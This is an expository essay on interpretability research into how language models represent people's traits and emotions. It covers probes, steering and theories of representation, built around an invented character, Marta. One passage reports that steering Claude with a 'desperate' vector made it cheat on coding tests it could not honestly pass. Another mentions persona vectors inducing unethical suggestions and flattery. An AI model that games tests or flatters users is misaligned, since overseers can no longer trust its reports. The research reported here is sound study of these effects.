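Emotions are closer to traits than drinks are, and Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 links them to people. They used the emotion vectors they had computed from stories and wrote 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions, each followed by a statement that mentions both people again. An invented example is "Marta is nervous but her brother is calm. He poured the tea while she found the map."

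At a later mention of one person, such as "she", the reading for that person's emotion vector was low in early layers and higher in later ones. The reading for the other person's emotion vector stayed low. A feature that only marked the topic would have been active for both people, so this is good evidence that the model ties each emotion to the right person. The rise in later layers also suggests that the model retrieves the emotion from earlier text, because the word "she" has no emotional content for the early layers to detect.

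However, the scenarios are easier than a story about Marta, because each emotion appears right next to the person who has it. A follow-up statement could also suit one emotion better than the other, as pouring tea suits a calm person. Swapping the emotions while keeping the follow-up identical would rule this out, as swapping roles does in the test with Marta and her brother.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

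Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model they studied represents an emotion in a conversation differently depending on whose turn it is. They had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with an emotion chosen at random for each speaker. From the human's turns, they computed separate vectors for the human's emotions and the assistant's emotions, and they then did the same from the assistant's turns.

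The vector for the human's anger during the human's turns was very similar to the vector for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turns. Both represent the current speaker's anger. The vectors for the other speaker's anger also resembled each other. But the vectors for the current speaker and the other speaker were almost perpendicular, even for the same emotion. The pattern held when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, and they found no significant representations specific to either role.

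They also steered the model with both kinds of vector after the message "Hi, Claude." With the present-speaker vector for "afraid", the model wrote as a frightened person asking for help. With the other-speaker vector, it reassured the user, writing "You're safe." The other-speaker vector for "angry" made the model apologise. The present-speaker vectors most similar to this vector were "sorry" (cosine similarity 0.36), "guilty" (0.34) and "docile" (0.33). An other-speaker vector therefore seems to combine what the other person feels with how the present speaker might react.

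The researchers also have present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for "stubborn", although their published examples concern other emotions. If stubbornness works like anger, its other-speaker vector might partly represent exasperation. Suppose Marta's brother begs her to turn the car round. While the model processes his words, it may represent her stubbornness in a direction almost perpendicular to the one it uses during her own lines. In that case, a researcher who checked only the present-speaker direction would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped representing her stubbornness.

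These directions alone also do not identify a person. In a conversation between Marta and her brother, "the other speaker is stubborn" refers to Marta when her brother is speaking and to her brother when she is. To attribute the trait to the right person, the model must also track who is speaking.

### The search for a state that stays on

Since the emotion vectors track only the emotion relevant at each token, Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that would show what a character feels throughout. They collected dialogues and stories for 15 emotions, each with an introduction stating how a character feels, and trained a probe on the activations during that character's turns. The probe's accuracy on held-out examples depended on what the character was doing:

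| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| expresses the emotion | 71.3% |
| hides it and displays another emotion | 76.0% |
| talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| tells a story about people with another emotion | 76.0% |
| discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

These results are above the 6.7% that guessing would give, but the researchers suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of the training examples. When they applied it to a large collection of natural documents, its readings were very low, and the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content.

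The way they made the examples supports this suspicion. For the neutral topics, they took dialogues with no emotional content and generated only the introduction, so the character's words could not reveal the emotion. In the other four cases, a model that had been told the emotion also wrote the character's words and may have left hints that the probe could learn. Accuracy was by far the lowest on the neutral dialogues, at 38.6%. That is still well above guessing, so some information from the introduction probably reached the later tokens.

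Another of their experiments shows directly that earlier context leaves such a trace. A user writes that their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in words that are the same in both versions. In late layers, the "happy" vector's reading was slightly higher for the good marriage throughout the description of the party, and much higher just before the assistant's reply, where the model has to produce either congratulations or sympathy.

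Vectors trained only on characters who hide their feelings were active when somebody denied or covered up an emotion, for example by saying "I am not angry" when anger would be natural. They did not track hidden emotions in general. When the researchers added the sadness vector, a man mourning his grandmother said he was fine. Similarly, a probe trained on politely stubborn characters could end up detecting politeness under pressure instead of stubbornness.

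Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that any lasting record the model has of a character's emotion is probably either nonlinear, in which case their probes would miss it, or implicit in the keys and values of earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it. Their search covered only one model and 15 emotions, so it does not rule out a constantly active direction for traits, but the same tools would probably have trouble finding one.

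### Eight characters and fifteen traits

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) ran the most direct test with traits in *Slot Machines*. They made 10,000 prompts, each introducing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the descriptions so that each implied one of 15 traits, such as patient, brave or independent. Stubbornness was not among them. For example, George watches raindrops run down the window and keeps smooth stones in his pockets for meetings.

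The researchers recorded Qwen3-32B's activations at each full stop, in layer 45 of 64. From each activation, they tried to predict the traits of all the characters introduced so far. Their probe had four classifiers, which they call slots, and learned which slot to use for each character at each point. They used separate slots because the model might represent "this character is patient" and "an earlier character was patient" in different directions.

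On prompts held out from training, the probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. It was less accurate for earlier characters, except the first, whose trait it could still read deep into the text. One slot specialised in the current character and another in the previous one, and their weights were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11).

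High accuracy for the current character is weaker evidence of binding than it seems, because each description is a separate block of text about one person, and a feature for the topic of the current paragraph would give the same result. The slot for the previous character is more informative because it shows that the model keeps two people's traits apart at the same token, but it could still represent the topic of the previous paragraph. Ruling this out would require mentioning George again after several other characters and checking whether his trait becomes readable at his name.

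Bogdan and Lindsey's questions to the model come closer to testing a link between name and trait. To answer "What is the tall entity's name?", the model used the current-character slot at the tokens about that person. It did not use the previous-character slot, although a probe could find the answer there. The previous-character slot did help the model say who came after Alice and notice when two neighbouring characters had opposite traits, as Marta and her brother do. But the example traits in these questions are plain words such as "tall", so the results may not apply to traits that a reader has to infer.

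In a story about Marta, a probe might detect stubbornness in the sentence where her brother turns back. The model could be representing either that he is stubborn or that the previous person, Marta, was, and a researcher might mistake the second for the first. The two slots use different directions, so a careful probe could distinguish these cases.

Many models do worse when one clause describes two people. Bogdan and Lindsey tested sentences like "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", where "food" has to be linked to both people. The open models they tested did little better than chance, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got such sentences right. A sentence such as "Marta ignored, and her brother heeded, the warnings" would be hard in the same way, even for a model that had no trouble with the longer version of the story.

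### When the model looks a trait up

The experiments on emotions and binding suggest how a model could handle a lasting trait without a feature that stays active. When Marta ignores the second warning, the model stores information about her at the tokens of that sentence. The stubbornness feature is inactive while the story describes the weather. When someone gives Marta advice a few pages later, attention retrieves the stored information, and the feature becomes active again as the model predicts her answer.

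If traits work like this, a researcher's results depend heavily on which tokens they measure. Suppose a passage of 200 tokens mentions Marta five times, and the stubbornness feature has a strength of 8 at those mentions and 0 elsewhere. The average over the passage is 5 × 8 / 200 = 0.2, a fortieth of the strength at her name. Averaging over a whole text, as many studies of trait directions do, could make a clear signal look negligible.

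Retrieval counts against one form of the strong version of the trait view, in which a single feature stays active for as long as the text is about a stubborn person. It does not count against the broader claim that the model represents the trait. People aren't always thinking about a friend's stubbornness either, but they remember it when they are about to offer advice. The trait counts as lasting because the information remains available and affects predictions on many later occasions.

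But retrieval alone doesn't support the claim, because the model might store only what happened. When Marta next appears, it could look up "heard two warnings, drove on" and infer from that how she is likely to respond, without ever having stored a conclusion about her character. Bogdan and Lindsey provide some evidence that models store such conclusions, since their probe could read the traits at the full stops before anyone had asked about them. A probe can also combine separate pieces of evidence into a trait, though, so their result is not conclusive.

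One test could give two characters the same trait, such as stubbornness, through different events. Marta ignores warnings about a bridge, while Paul refuses for years to apologise to his sister. If the model stores only events, the information retrieved at the two names should have little in common beyond what any two characters share. If it stores the trait, the representations retrieved at the two names should point partly in the same direction, and should be more similar to each other than to that of a third character who has an equally dramatic past but is easy to persuade.

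A second experiment could test whether that information follows the person. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a suitable intervention for simple pairs of entities and attributes. The researchers average the activations at the name in a question over many prompts, separately for names from the first and second pairs. They then subtract one average from the activation at a new name and add the other, to see whether the model gives the wrong entity's attribute. In the story, the same change at a later mention of Marta should make the model retrieve the information about her brother instead. The stubbornness reading at her name should fall, and "she took the advice" should become more likely.

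## Whether the model uses its trait features

Even if a researcher can read Marta's stubbornness wherever her name appears, the model may ignore it when predicting what she does next. Suppose a neuron in a later layer multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the products. If w is the list of weights and the activation moves by α along the stubbornness direction v, the neuron's input changes by

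α (w · v)

If w and v are perpendicular, this is zero for any α. If the same holds for everything else that reads the activation, stubbornness can be perfectly readable without affecting the output.

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers change it and watch the output. Steering shows only whether later layers respond to the feature, while removal shows whether the model was relying on it. If u is a direction of length 1, one way to remove it is to replace the activation x with

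x − (x · u − m) u

where m is the average reading along u in comparable text. If the reading for Marta is 8 and the average for drivers is 3, the researcher subtracts 5u. Setting the reading to zero would be riskier, because zero may itself be an unusual value. If removal has no effect, the model may still use the trait, since it could hold the same information in a second direction or work it out again in a later layer.

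### Readable but unused

The slot that Bogdan and Lindsey found for the previous character holds readable information that the model often doesn't use. In one test, they gave Qwen3-32B 200 lists such as "Zed is strong. Alice is funny. Bob is cool" and measured how likely it was to say that the list included somebody tall. Then they ran a version in which Alice is tall and patched the first run by copying in the activations from her sentence. This made the model more likely to say that somebody was tall. Copying the activations from Bob's sentence instead, where the previous-character slot holds Alice's trait, had almost no effect.

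That slot did help the model detect conflicts between neighbours, so a model can use information about a trait for one purpose but not another.

Many trait features are also better for detecting a trait than for steering the model. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, fewer than a fifth of the candidate features passed the psychologists' check for a visible steering effect. The psychologists rejected almost two thirds of those that a judge model had accepted. One conscientiousness feature, in layer 23, was active on 88.4% of conscientious reactions and 9.6% of careless ones. This gap was wider than that of the layer 7 feature the researchers chose for the trait (69.4% against 6.2%), yet steering with the layer 23 feature hardly changed the model's responses. At every strength, the model wrote that it would remain calm and focused in a complex situation.

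Zhang and colleagues only asked how the model itself would behave, so they go too far in inferring that the layer 23 feature is largely irrelevant to the output. The model might use the feature to predict that a careful character will pack an umbrella, but not to describe its own conduct. Their earlier paper, *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, says more cautiously that a feature's response to the input does not always match its effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, likewise found that features rarely score high on measures of both.

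### Changing the model's own personality

To steer with a feature, Zhang and colleagues added

α φ d

to the activations, where d is the feature's decoder direction, φ is its highest recorded activation and α is the strength. At α = 1, they added the feature at its recorded maximum, and at α = −1 they subtracted the same amount.

The researchers tested one feature per trait on TRAIT, a set of realistic situations in which a user asks for advice. The model had to write out its reasoning and pick one of several options, each typical of a high or low level of the trait. The trait score is the share of valid answers in which the model picked a high-trait option. Answers were invalid if they were incoherent, ignored the instructions or contained no identifiable choice.

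| Trait | Score: subtracted / unsteered / added | Valid answers: subtracted / unsteered / added |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 62.8% / 70.5% / 78.5% | 99.4% / 96.0% / 94.2% |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9% / 87.0% / 90.4% | 98.5% / 95.8% / 96.1% |
| Extraversion | 39.7% / 44.6% / 66.1% | 97.2% / 97.7% / 98.5% |
| Neuroticism | 10.2% / 21.2% / 44.1% | 94.4% / 95.9% / 96.1% |
| Openness | 51.6% / 52.1% / 54.4% | 94.7% / 95.9% / 95.1% |

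All five scores moved in the expected direction, and at least 94% of answers stayed valid. The 2.7-point difference in openness is too small to mean much, because with 1,000 questions per condition, two independent sets of answers would typically differ by about 2 points by chance.

The paper reports no control with random directions of the same length. A random direction could also raise a score when added and lower it when subtracted, because small effects are roughly linear. It would have a 50% chance of moving a given trait the expected way, so all five traits would match by chance 1 time in 32. The control would still help by showing how large such chance shifts usually are.

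The researchers then used the same features on SocialEval, which measures how accurately a model answers questions about social situations. The table shows some of the gains and losses.

| Trait | Ability | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | anger management | 29.4% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Agreeableness | creative skill | 66.7% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| Conscientiousness | responsibility management | 44.6% | 57.1% | 61.8% |
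| Extraversion | artistic skill | 46.2% | 61.5% | 76.9% |
| Extraversion | goal regulation | 45.3% | 38.9% | 28.9% |
| Neuroticism | creative skill | 48.3% | 63.3% | 72.4% |
| Neuroticism | responsibility management | 65.5% | 57.1% | 43.1% |
| Openness | adaptability | 49.1% | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| Openness | responsibility management | 63.8% | 57.1% | 50.9% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that these patterns match research on people, in which conscientious people tend to be more responsible and neurotic people less so. The neuroticism feature lowered scores for responsibility and raised them for creativity, which would be odd if it only made the model sound anxious.

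But the details are less impressive. Adding agreeableness did not improve anger management, and the apparent benefit comes entirely from lower scores when it was subtracted. The artistic skill scores are consistent with a test of only 13 questions, in which case the gain from extraversion would be two more correct answers. For four abilities, including impulse regulation, the scores in the extraversion and neuroticism tables are identical to four decimal places in every condition. That suggests a copying error, since the two features come from different layers. The researchers also don't report predicting the patterns in advance, and personality research is extensive enough that many possible results would match some finding in it.

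### Persona vectors and preferences

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* steered with trait directions instead of SAE features. Adding the direction for evil made models suggest unethical acts, and adding the one for flattery made them ingratiate themselves with the user. Steering a model away from a trait it had picked up in further training also worked, but made the model less capable in general. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) uses similar directions as a personality test. The test measures where a model's ordinary answers fall between those it gives when told to show a trait and those it gives when told to avoid it.

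Sofroniew and colleagues steered preferences more selectively. They listed 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping to defraud elderly people, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose one from each of 4,032 ordered pairs. They used the choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the rating used in chess. An activity's score had a correlation of 0.71 with the reading for "blissful" on the activity's words and −0.74 with the reading for "hostile".

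They then steered only at the tokens of half the activities and kept the other half as controls. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time over an equally rated one would then be chosen 77% or 15% of the time, respectively. Across 35 emotion vectors, the steering effects closely followed the original correlations between readings and scores (r = 0.85).

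The two vectors' readings predicted preferences about equally well in all the layers tested, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones. In the other layers, the information was readable, but the choice apparently did not depend on it. The design is also a useful model for an experiment with Marta and her brother, because it changes only one of the two options.

### Other explanations for a steering effect

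Steering might only make related words more likely. A direction added to the activations can directly raise the output scores of tokens such as "refused" and "never". Once the model has written a few of these, it may continue in the same style. TRAIT's multiple-choice format does not rule this out, because the model writes its reasoning before it chooses.

The strongest evidence against this explanation comes from programming tasks that Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude, with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they raised the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to 0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. On one task, a strength of 0.05 raised it from 30% to 100%, and the published example of a steered transcript shows no visible desperation. If steering changes a model's strategy but not its tone, the change is hard to explain by a few words becoming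 more likely. A test for stubbornness could also look at actions, such as whether a driver starts the engine.

Large additions can also activate parts of the model that are normally inactive. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(r − 6), where r is the reading for stubbornness, and r never exceeds 5 in ordinary text, so the neuron always outputs 0 there. If steering raises r to 9, the neuron outputs 3. The model's behavior may then change because of a neuron that has no effect when the model processes text about Marta without steering.

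Ma, Zhang and Weng build this limit into their theory. They assume that a small shift δ along or near a trait direction u changes the trait score by

a (δ · u) + error, where |error| ≤ L ‖δ‖²

and a and L are constants. Doubling the shift doubles the first term but can quadruple the error, so an experiment with a large shift may say little about the model's normal behaviour.

The preference test used a large shift, half the average length of an activation (a strength of 0.5). The "blissful" readings on the 64 activities ranged from −0.019 to 0.038 without steering. If these are cosine similarities, like several other readings in the paper, steering raised them to about 0.45, more than ten times the highest natural value. At a strength of 0.3, the model called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it described making someone's day brighter and no longer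 mentioned fraud. Part of the 212-point rise may therefore come from the model failing to identify the activity. The cheating results are more convincing because they needed only a tenth of the preference test's strength.

In their experiment on conflicting neighbours, Bogdan and Lindsey scaled their steering vectors down to a tenth because stronger steering made the model report the steered person's own trait as unknown. They also measured the difference between adding and subtracting each vector, which cancels damage that occurs in both directions. By contrast, *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* tested strengths of up to five times a feature's recorded maximum.

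Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a subtler problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for stubborn people and −1 for compliant ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but changing it would affect later layers. The model predicts stubborn behaviour through some other computation.

The direction (1, 1)/√2 separates the two groups perfectly. Adding (1, 1) to a compliant person's activation, (−1, 0), produces (0, 1), which has the same reading along this direction as a stubborn person's activation, (1, 0). The second number is now 1, so the later layers respond. A researcher would conclude that the model uses this direction, although on ordinary text it uses neither number. Removing the direction can also mislead, because it changes a stubborn person's activation to (0.5, −0.5), which again alters the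 second number.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. Some methods are also less exposed to the problem than others. A trait direction computed from averages would be (1, 0) in this example, because the groups differ only in the first number, and steering with it would correctly have no effect. An SAE is also unlikely to learn a direction that includes a number that is always zero. The risk is greater when researchers search many directions for one that is both readable and effective, because the misleading direction meets both criteria.

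### Comparisons with prompts and simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making Gemma 2 models write about a chosen concept. Prompting worked best, and SAE features did worse than several simple baselines. Arad and colleagues later improved SAE steering two- to threefold by discarding features with little influence on the output, which made it competitive with methods trained on labelled examples.

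In a newer study of personality traits, Zhang and colleagues compared steering with SAE features to a prompt that assigned the model a personality and to a trait direction computed from averages. The table shows the difference in percentage points between the high and low conditions on TRAIT.

| Trait | SAE feature | Personality prompt | Trait direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 15.7 | 14.9 | 38.5 |
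| Conscientiousness | 7.5 | 3.9 | −4.8 |
| Extraversion | 26.4 | 35.8 | 15.2 |
| Neuroticism | 34.0 | 9.5 | 80.2 |
| Openness | 2.7 | 21.3 | 26.2 |

No method did best on every trait. The 80.2 for neuroticism is nearly meaningless, because only 14% of answers were valid when the researchers added the direction and 28% when they subtracted it. In one invalid answer, the model repeated more than twenty times that it felt stuck. The trait direction for extraversion lowered the score whether they added or subtracted it, so its gap of 15.2 points doesn't show success either. The comparison also favours the SAE features, because the researchers chose them for their visible effects on the model's answers. They took the strength for the trait directions from an earlier study, and another strength might have worked better.

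A method's success at controlling a model is weak evidence about how the model normally works. Researchers could get better evidence by prompting a model to show a trait and removing the prompt's effect on the trait's feature. Suppose a prompt to be extraverted raises the trait score from 45% to 65%, but only to 57% when the researcher holds the extraversion feature at its usual level. The feature would then account for 8 of the 20 percentage points, and the prompt would have produced the other 12 in other ways.

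### From the model's behaviour to Marta's

Nearly all of these experiments use a feature to change the model's own behavior, for example by making it give more anxious advice, prefer another activity or cheat on a test. They do not show that the model uses the feature to predict what a described person will do.

A model might use the same features to display a trait itself and to predict how others with that trait will behave. Marks and colleagues found that the assistant and characters in pretraining text share features for traits such as secrecy. But Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion are almost perpendicular. A direction that makes the assistant stubborn could therefore be the wrong one for predicting how someone else will behave.

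A few experiments come closer to testing whether the model uses its trait features. In one, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude "How does he feel?" without saying who he was, and steered it with emotion vectors at the start of its answer. Each vector made the matching emotion word more likely. With the "desperate" vector, the model invented a man who kept begging. However, no text described him, so the model had no existing representation of him to change, and the vectors tend to promote emotion words anyway.

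The researchers also wrote short scenes about a man called David. In one, his grandmother has died and Alice offers to help. Without steering, David said he felt lost. When the researchers steered against the sadness vector, he said, "I'm so glad you're here. I'm really excited about this." Steering changed how a described character behaved and overrode the text's description of him. But the researchers steered while the model was writing David's reply, so the steering might have made any speaker sound more cheerful. The scene had no second character whose lines could serve as a control.

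Bogdan and Lindsey intervened in a better place, the tokens about each person. They took a list in which Alice is tall and Carol is funny, and replaced the activations for both women with those from a version where the traits were swapped. The model's answer to who was tall shifted from Alice towards Carol. This shows that changing the activations at the tokens about a person can change the model's answers about that person. But the list stated the traits outright, the patch replaced whole activations instead of one feature, and the question was about a trait rather than a future action.

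Interventions on other properties suggest that an experiment on traits is feasible. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues changed a model's representations of beliefs, which changed its performance on tests of reasoning about other minds. Chen and colleagues changed a model's representations of its user's attributes, such as age and gender, which changed its behavior.

### Changing Marta and not her brother

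No published study appears to have changed a trait feature for one described person and measured the effect on the model's predictions about that person's behaviour. Such an experiment could start with the story in which Marta ignores two warnings and her brother turns back. In a later scene, a mechanic tells them both that their tyres are worn. The researcher would change the trait feature for one of them, end the text after "Marta" or "Her brother", and compare the probabilities of "kept driving on them" and "had them replaced", neither of which contains a trait word.

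The researcher would use the removal formula to lower the stubbornness reading at Marta's tokens to the average for other people. These tokens include later mentions of her and the full stop after the description of her drive to the bridge, where the model may store what it has inferred about her. The researcher would leave the brother's tokens unchanged. The table gives invented probabilities of ignoring the mechanic for four possible outcomes.

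| | Marta | Her brother |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 70% | 20% |
| The model uses the trait and ties it to Marta | 40% | 20% |
| The model uses the trait only as a topic | 50% | 10% |
| The trait is readable but unused | 70% | 20% |
| The change damages the model's grasp of the story | 55% | 45% |

Intervening only on Marta's tokens can still affect the results for her brother. If his sentence follows hers, attention will carry traces of the change into his activations. The model's output about him might also depend partly on the contrast with his sister. The researcher could put him first in half the stories, and in another version hold his activations at their original values.

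Several controls would help rule out accidental effects. Neither a random direction of the same size nor a direction for generosity should consistently change the prediction for Marta. Changing the stubbornness reading at the mechanic's tokens should have little effect on that prediction. The intervention on Marta should not affect whether she orders tea or coffee. Raising the reading at her brother's tokens should make him more likely to ignore the mechanic.

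The words "drove to the bridge anyway" would still be in the story, so the model could infer the trait again after the researcher had removed it. The intervention should therefore cover a range of layers. To measure how much any change at these tokens could achieve, the researcher could also replace all the activations there with those from a version of the same length in which Marta turns back. If this lowers the probability that she ignores the mechanic from 70% to 30%, and changing only the stubbornness direction lowers it to 40%, the direction accounts for 30 of the 40 points. If it accounts for only 2 points, the model is probably relying on something else, such as a record of what she did at the bridge.

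## What it takes for an activation to represent a trait

Suppose that in the experiment with the mechanic, lowering the stubbornness reading at Marta's tokens makes the model predict that she will replace her tyres. One researcher concludes that the model represented her as stubborn. Another accepts the results but denies this, because the model has never dealt with a stubborn person. They disagree about what "represent" means, which philosophers debated long before language models existed.

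*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the meanings of "represent" in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into three levels. At the first level, a state represents anything it carries information about, so your heart rate represents how excited you are. The second level also requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. The third requires the system to actually use the information. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because each suits different research. They place methods that compare patterns of similarity in two systems at the second level. The match between Qwen's trait directions and human ratings is evidence of that kind.

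### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes a test in language models for each of three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. A set of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property.

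Harding measures information with

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Suppose 50 of 100 stories have a stubborn main character, which makes the initial uncertainty 1 bit. A feature is active in 40 of those stories and in 10 of the others. Someone who guesses from the feature will be wrong 20% of the time, which corresponds to 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the feature carries 0.28 bits about stubbornness. A count of refusals could carry just as much.

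Harding's test for use is a stricter version of removing the stubbornness direction and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. The change to the activation has to make every plausible probe for stubbornness less certain, because nobody knows how the later layers read the activation. It also has to leave probes for other properties, such as Marta's age or mood, almost unaffected.

To test for misrepresentation, a researcher corrects the activation instead of erasing information from it. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. A researcher would change the activation so that probes identify "waltzes" as a noun, leaving everything else unchanged. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. A model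 whose activations carry no information about stubbornness has no representation of it, so it can't misrepresent who is stubborn.

Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than a complete definition. Experiments can only approximate the tests, so representation becomes a matter of degree, and the threshold for counting an activation as a representation depends on what a researcher wants to explain.

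### Why the possibility of error matters

A feature might be active both for Marta, who is stubborn, and for Ines, who asked the clerk to look again because she had seen the file. It seems natural to say that the feature misrepresents Ines as stubborn. But if representation is only correlation, the feature represents "stubborn, or persistent for a good reason", which is true of both women.

If a mental state means whatever it correlates with, it can never be mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem and associate it with Jerry Fodor. The online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* gives a classic example, in which someone sees a cow through the window at night and takes it for a horse. Under the correlation view, the person's mental state means "horse, or cow at night", so the person made no mistake. Baker and colleagues make the same point with glasses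 that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer's visual states carry as much information as anyone else's, yet the wearer reaches to the left for things on the right. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) draws the distinction that a representation, unlike information, can be false.

To call some responses mistakes, we need a standard, and many philosophers base it on function. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it fails to, because pumping blood explains why hearts evolved. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating horses and malfunction when it responds to a cow. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes that in Nicholas Shea's version of this theory, functions need not come from biological evolution. Training could therefore supply them. If training kept a feature because it helped to predict what stubborn characters do, the feature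 would be malfunctioning when it activates for Ines.

One speaker in the dialogue objects that language models are trained to predict tokens, so a model that predicts them well isn't misrepresenting anything by its own standard, even when it writes that the earth is flat. A commenter suggests looking at what follows from the supposed mistake. Someone who takes the cow for a horse expects to see a horse when they shine a torch on it, and is wrong. They would not be wrong if they had expected either animal. This answer works well for traits because training scores a model's predictions of what characters do next. If the model predicts that Ines will reject good advice as often as Marta does, but women like Ines usually take it, the prediction is wrong by the standard used in training.

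Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that a state represents a feature of the world or the text if it carries information about that feature, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Harding adds a condition about misrepresentation, on the grounds that misrepresentation should explain a model's failures. Yetman leaves this condition out, replying that a system can succeed with an inaccurate representation or fail with an accurate one. A driver whose map of Toronto is right only about the highways will do fine by keeping to them, and even a perfect map will get a driver lost if it is held the wrong way round.

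This is a good objection to Harding's test, since correcting the side streets on the first map would not help its owner. It is weaker against the condition, which requires only that error be possible, because the side streets on that map are wrong whether or not anyone drives down them. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. A map of Toronto helps with any route through the city, and a representation of Marta as stubborn should likewise help predict more than her answer to one mechanic.

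### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more because they want to know when an internal state works like a belief. They look for a representation of truth, meaning an internal marking of statements as true or false that the model uses in generating text. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

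| Standard | For beliefs in general | For Marta's stubbornness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | mostly right on settled questions | high readings for characters who are clearly stubborn |
| Coherence | consistent across rewordings, negations and combinations | the same result for "Marta is more stubborn than her brother" and "her brother is less stubborn than Marta" |
| Uniformity | one way of reading the activations works for all subjects | one direction works for toddlers, generals and drivers |
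| Use | the model relies on it to produce its output | it affects what the model expects Marta to do |

Accuracy and use correspond roughly to Harding's first two conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the third redundant for beliefs, because anything that can mark a true statement as true can also mark a false one as true. They say coherence and uniformity have no counterpart for linguistic properties, such as being the subject of a sentence. Yetman thinks accuracy, coherence and uniformity may be reasonable conditions on belief but not on representation in general.

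Stubbornness is a property, but "Marta is stubborn" is a claim that can be true or false, and that a writer can deny or combine with other claims. If someone says that a model takes Marta to be stubborn, it therefore seems fair to require that the model's representation be coherent across such claims. It is less clearly fair to require this of a feature that only detects stubborn behaviour. Testing for coherence also helps catch faulty probes. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested published truth probes that scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated statements, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. A trait probe that gave "Nobody could call Marta stubborn" a high score for stubbornness would have the same defect.

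Accuracy is harder to apply to traits because it needs settled cases, and people can disagree about whether a colleague is stubborn or principled. Even on settled cases, a probe for truth may have learned something that coincides with truth, such as what most Westerners believe. A probe for stubbornness may similarly have learned whom most readers would call stubborn. For an invented character, it isn't clear what further fact could distinguish being stubborn from being called stubborn by most readers.

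Uniformity bears mainly on whether a model has one feature for a trait. Herrmann and Levinstein describe it as a pragmatic requirement that makes a representation useful to researchers. If a model tracked truth piecemeal, they would say it had beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. By analogy, a model with separate mechanisms for stubborn toddlers and stubborn generals could still keep track of who is stubborn. Even truth may not be represented uniformly. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

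### The ironic narrator

An invented story shows how these conditions apply to a mistake about a person: "Ines, stubborn creature that she is, refused to sign the contract until she had read it. The salesman was heartbroken." The narrator is being ironic and thinks Ines is sensible. A week later, a doctor tells her to rest a sprained ankle. The stubbornness feature is active at the word "stubborn" and again at her name in the scene with the doctor, and the model assigns a 70% probability to her going for a run.

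The activity at "stubborn" is not a mistake, because the narrator did use the word. Later layers may also give it less weight, as they did in Claude when a user denied feeling an emotion. The activity at her name is more likely to be a mistake, but it could still correctly represent how the narrator talks about her. Lowering the feature at her name would help to distinguish these possibilities.

| | The feature records the narrator's description | The feature represents Ines's character |
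|---|---|---|
| Probability that the narrator calls her "impossible" next | falls | changes little |
| Probability that she goes for a run | changes little | falls |
| Verdict on the original activity | correct | mistaken, if she is in fact sensible |

Ines is invented, so nobody can check what she is really like. But how such stories continue provides a standard. Suppose a researcher finds ten stories with this kind of irony, and in nine of them the woman takes the good advice. The model gave that outcome 30%. Its average loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, is

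−0.9 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.7 = 1.12

The researcher then sets the feature at the woman's name to its usual value for sensible people, and the probability that she takes the advice rises to 80%. The loss falls to 0.36, so by Harding's test the feature had misrepresented her. If seven of the ten women had ignored their doctors, a 70% chance of ignoring the advice would have been the right prediction, and the same change would have made the prediction worse.

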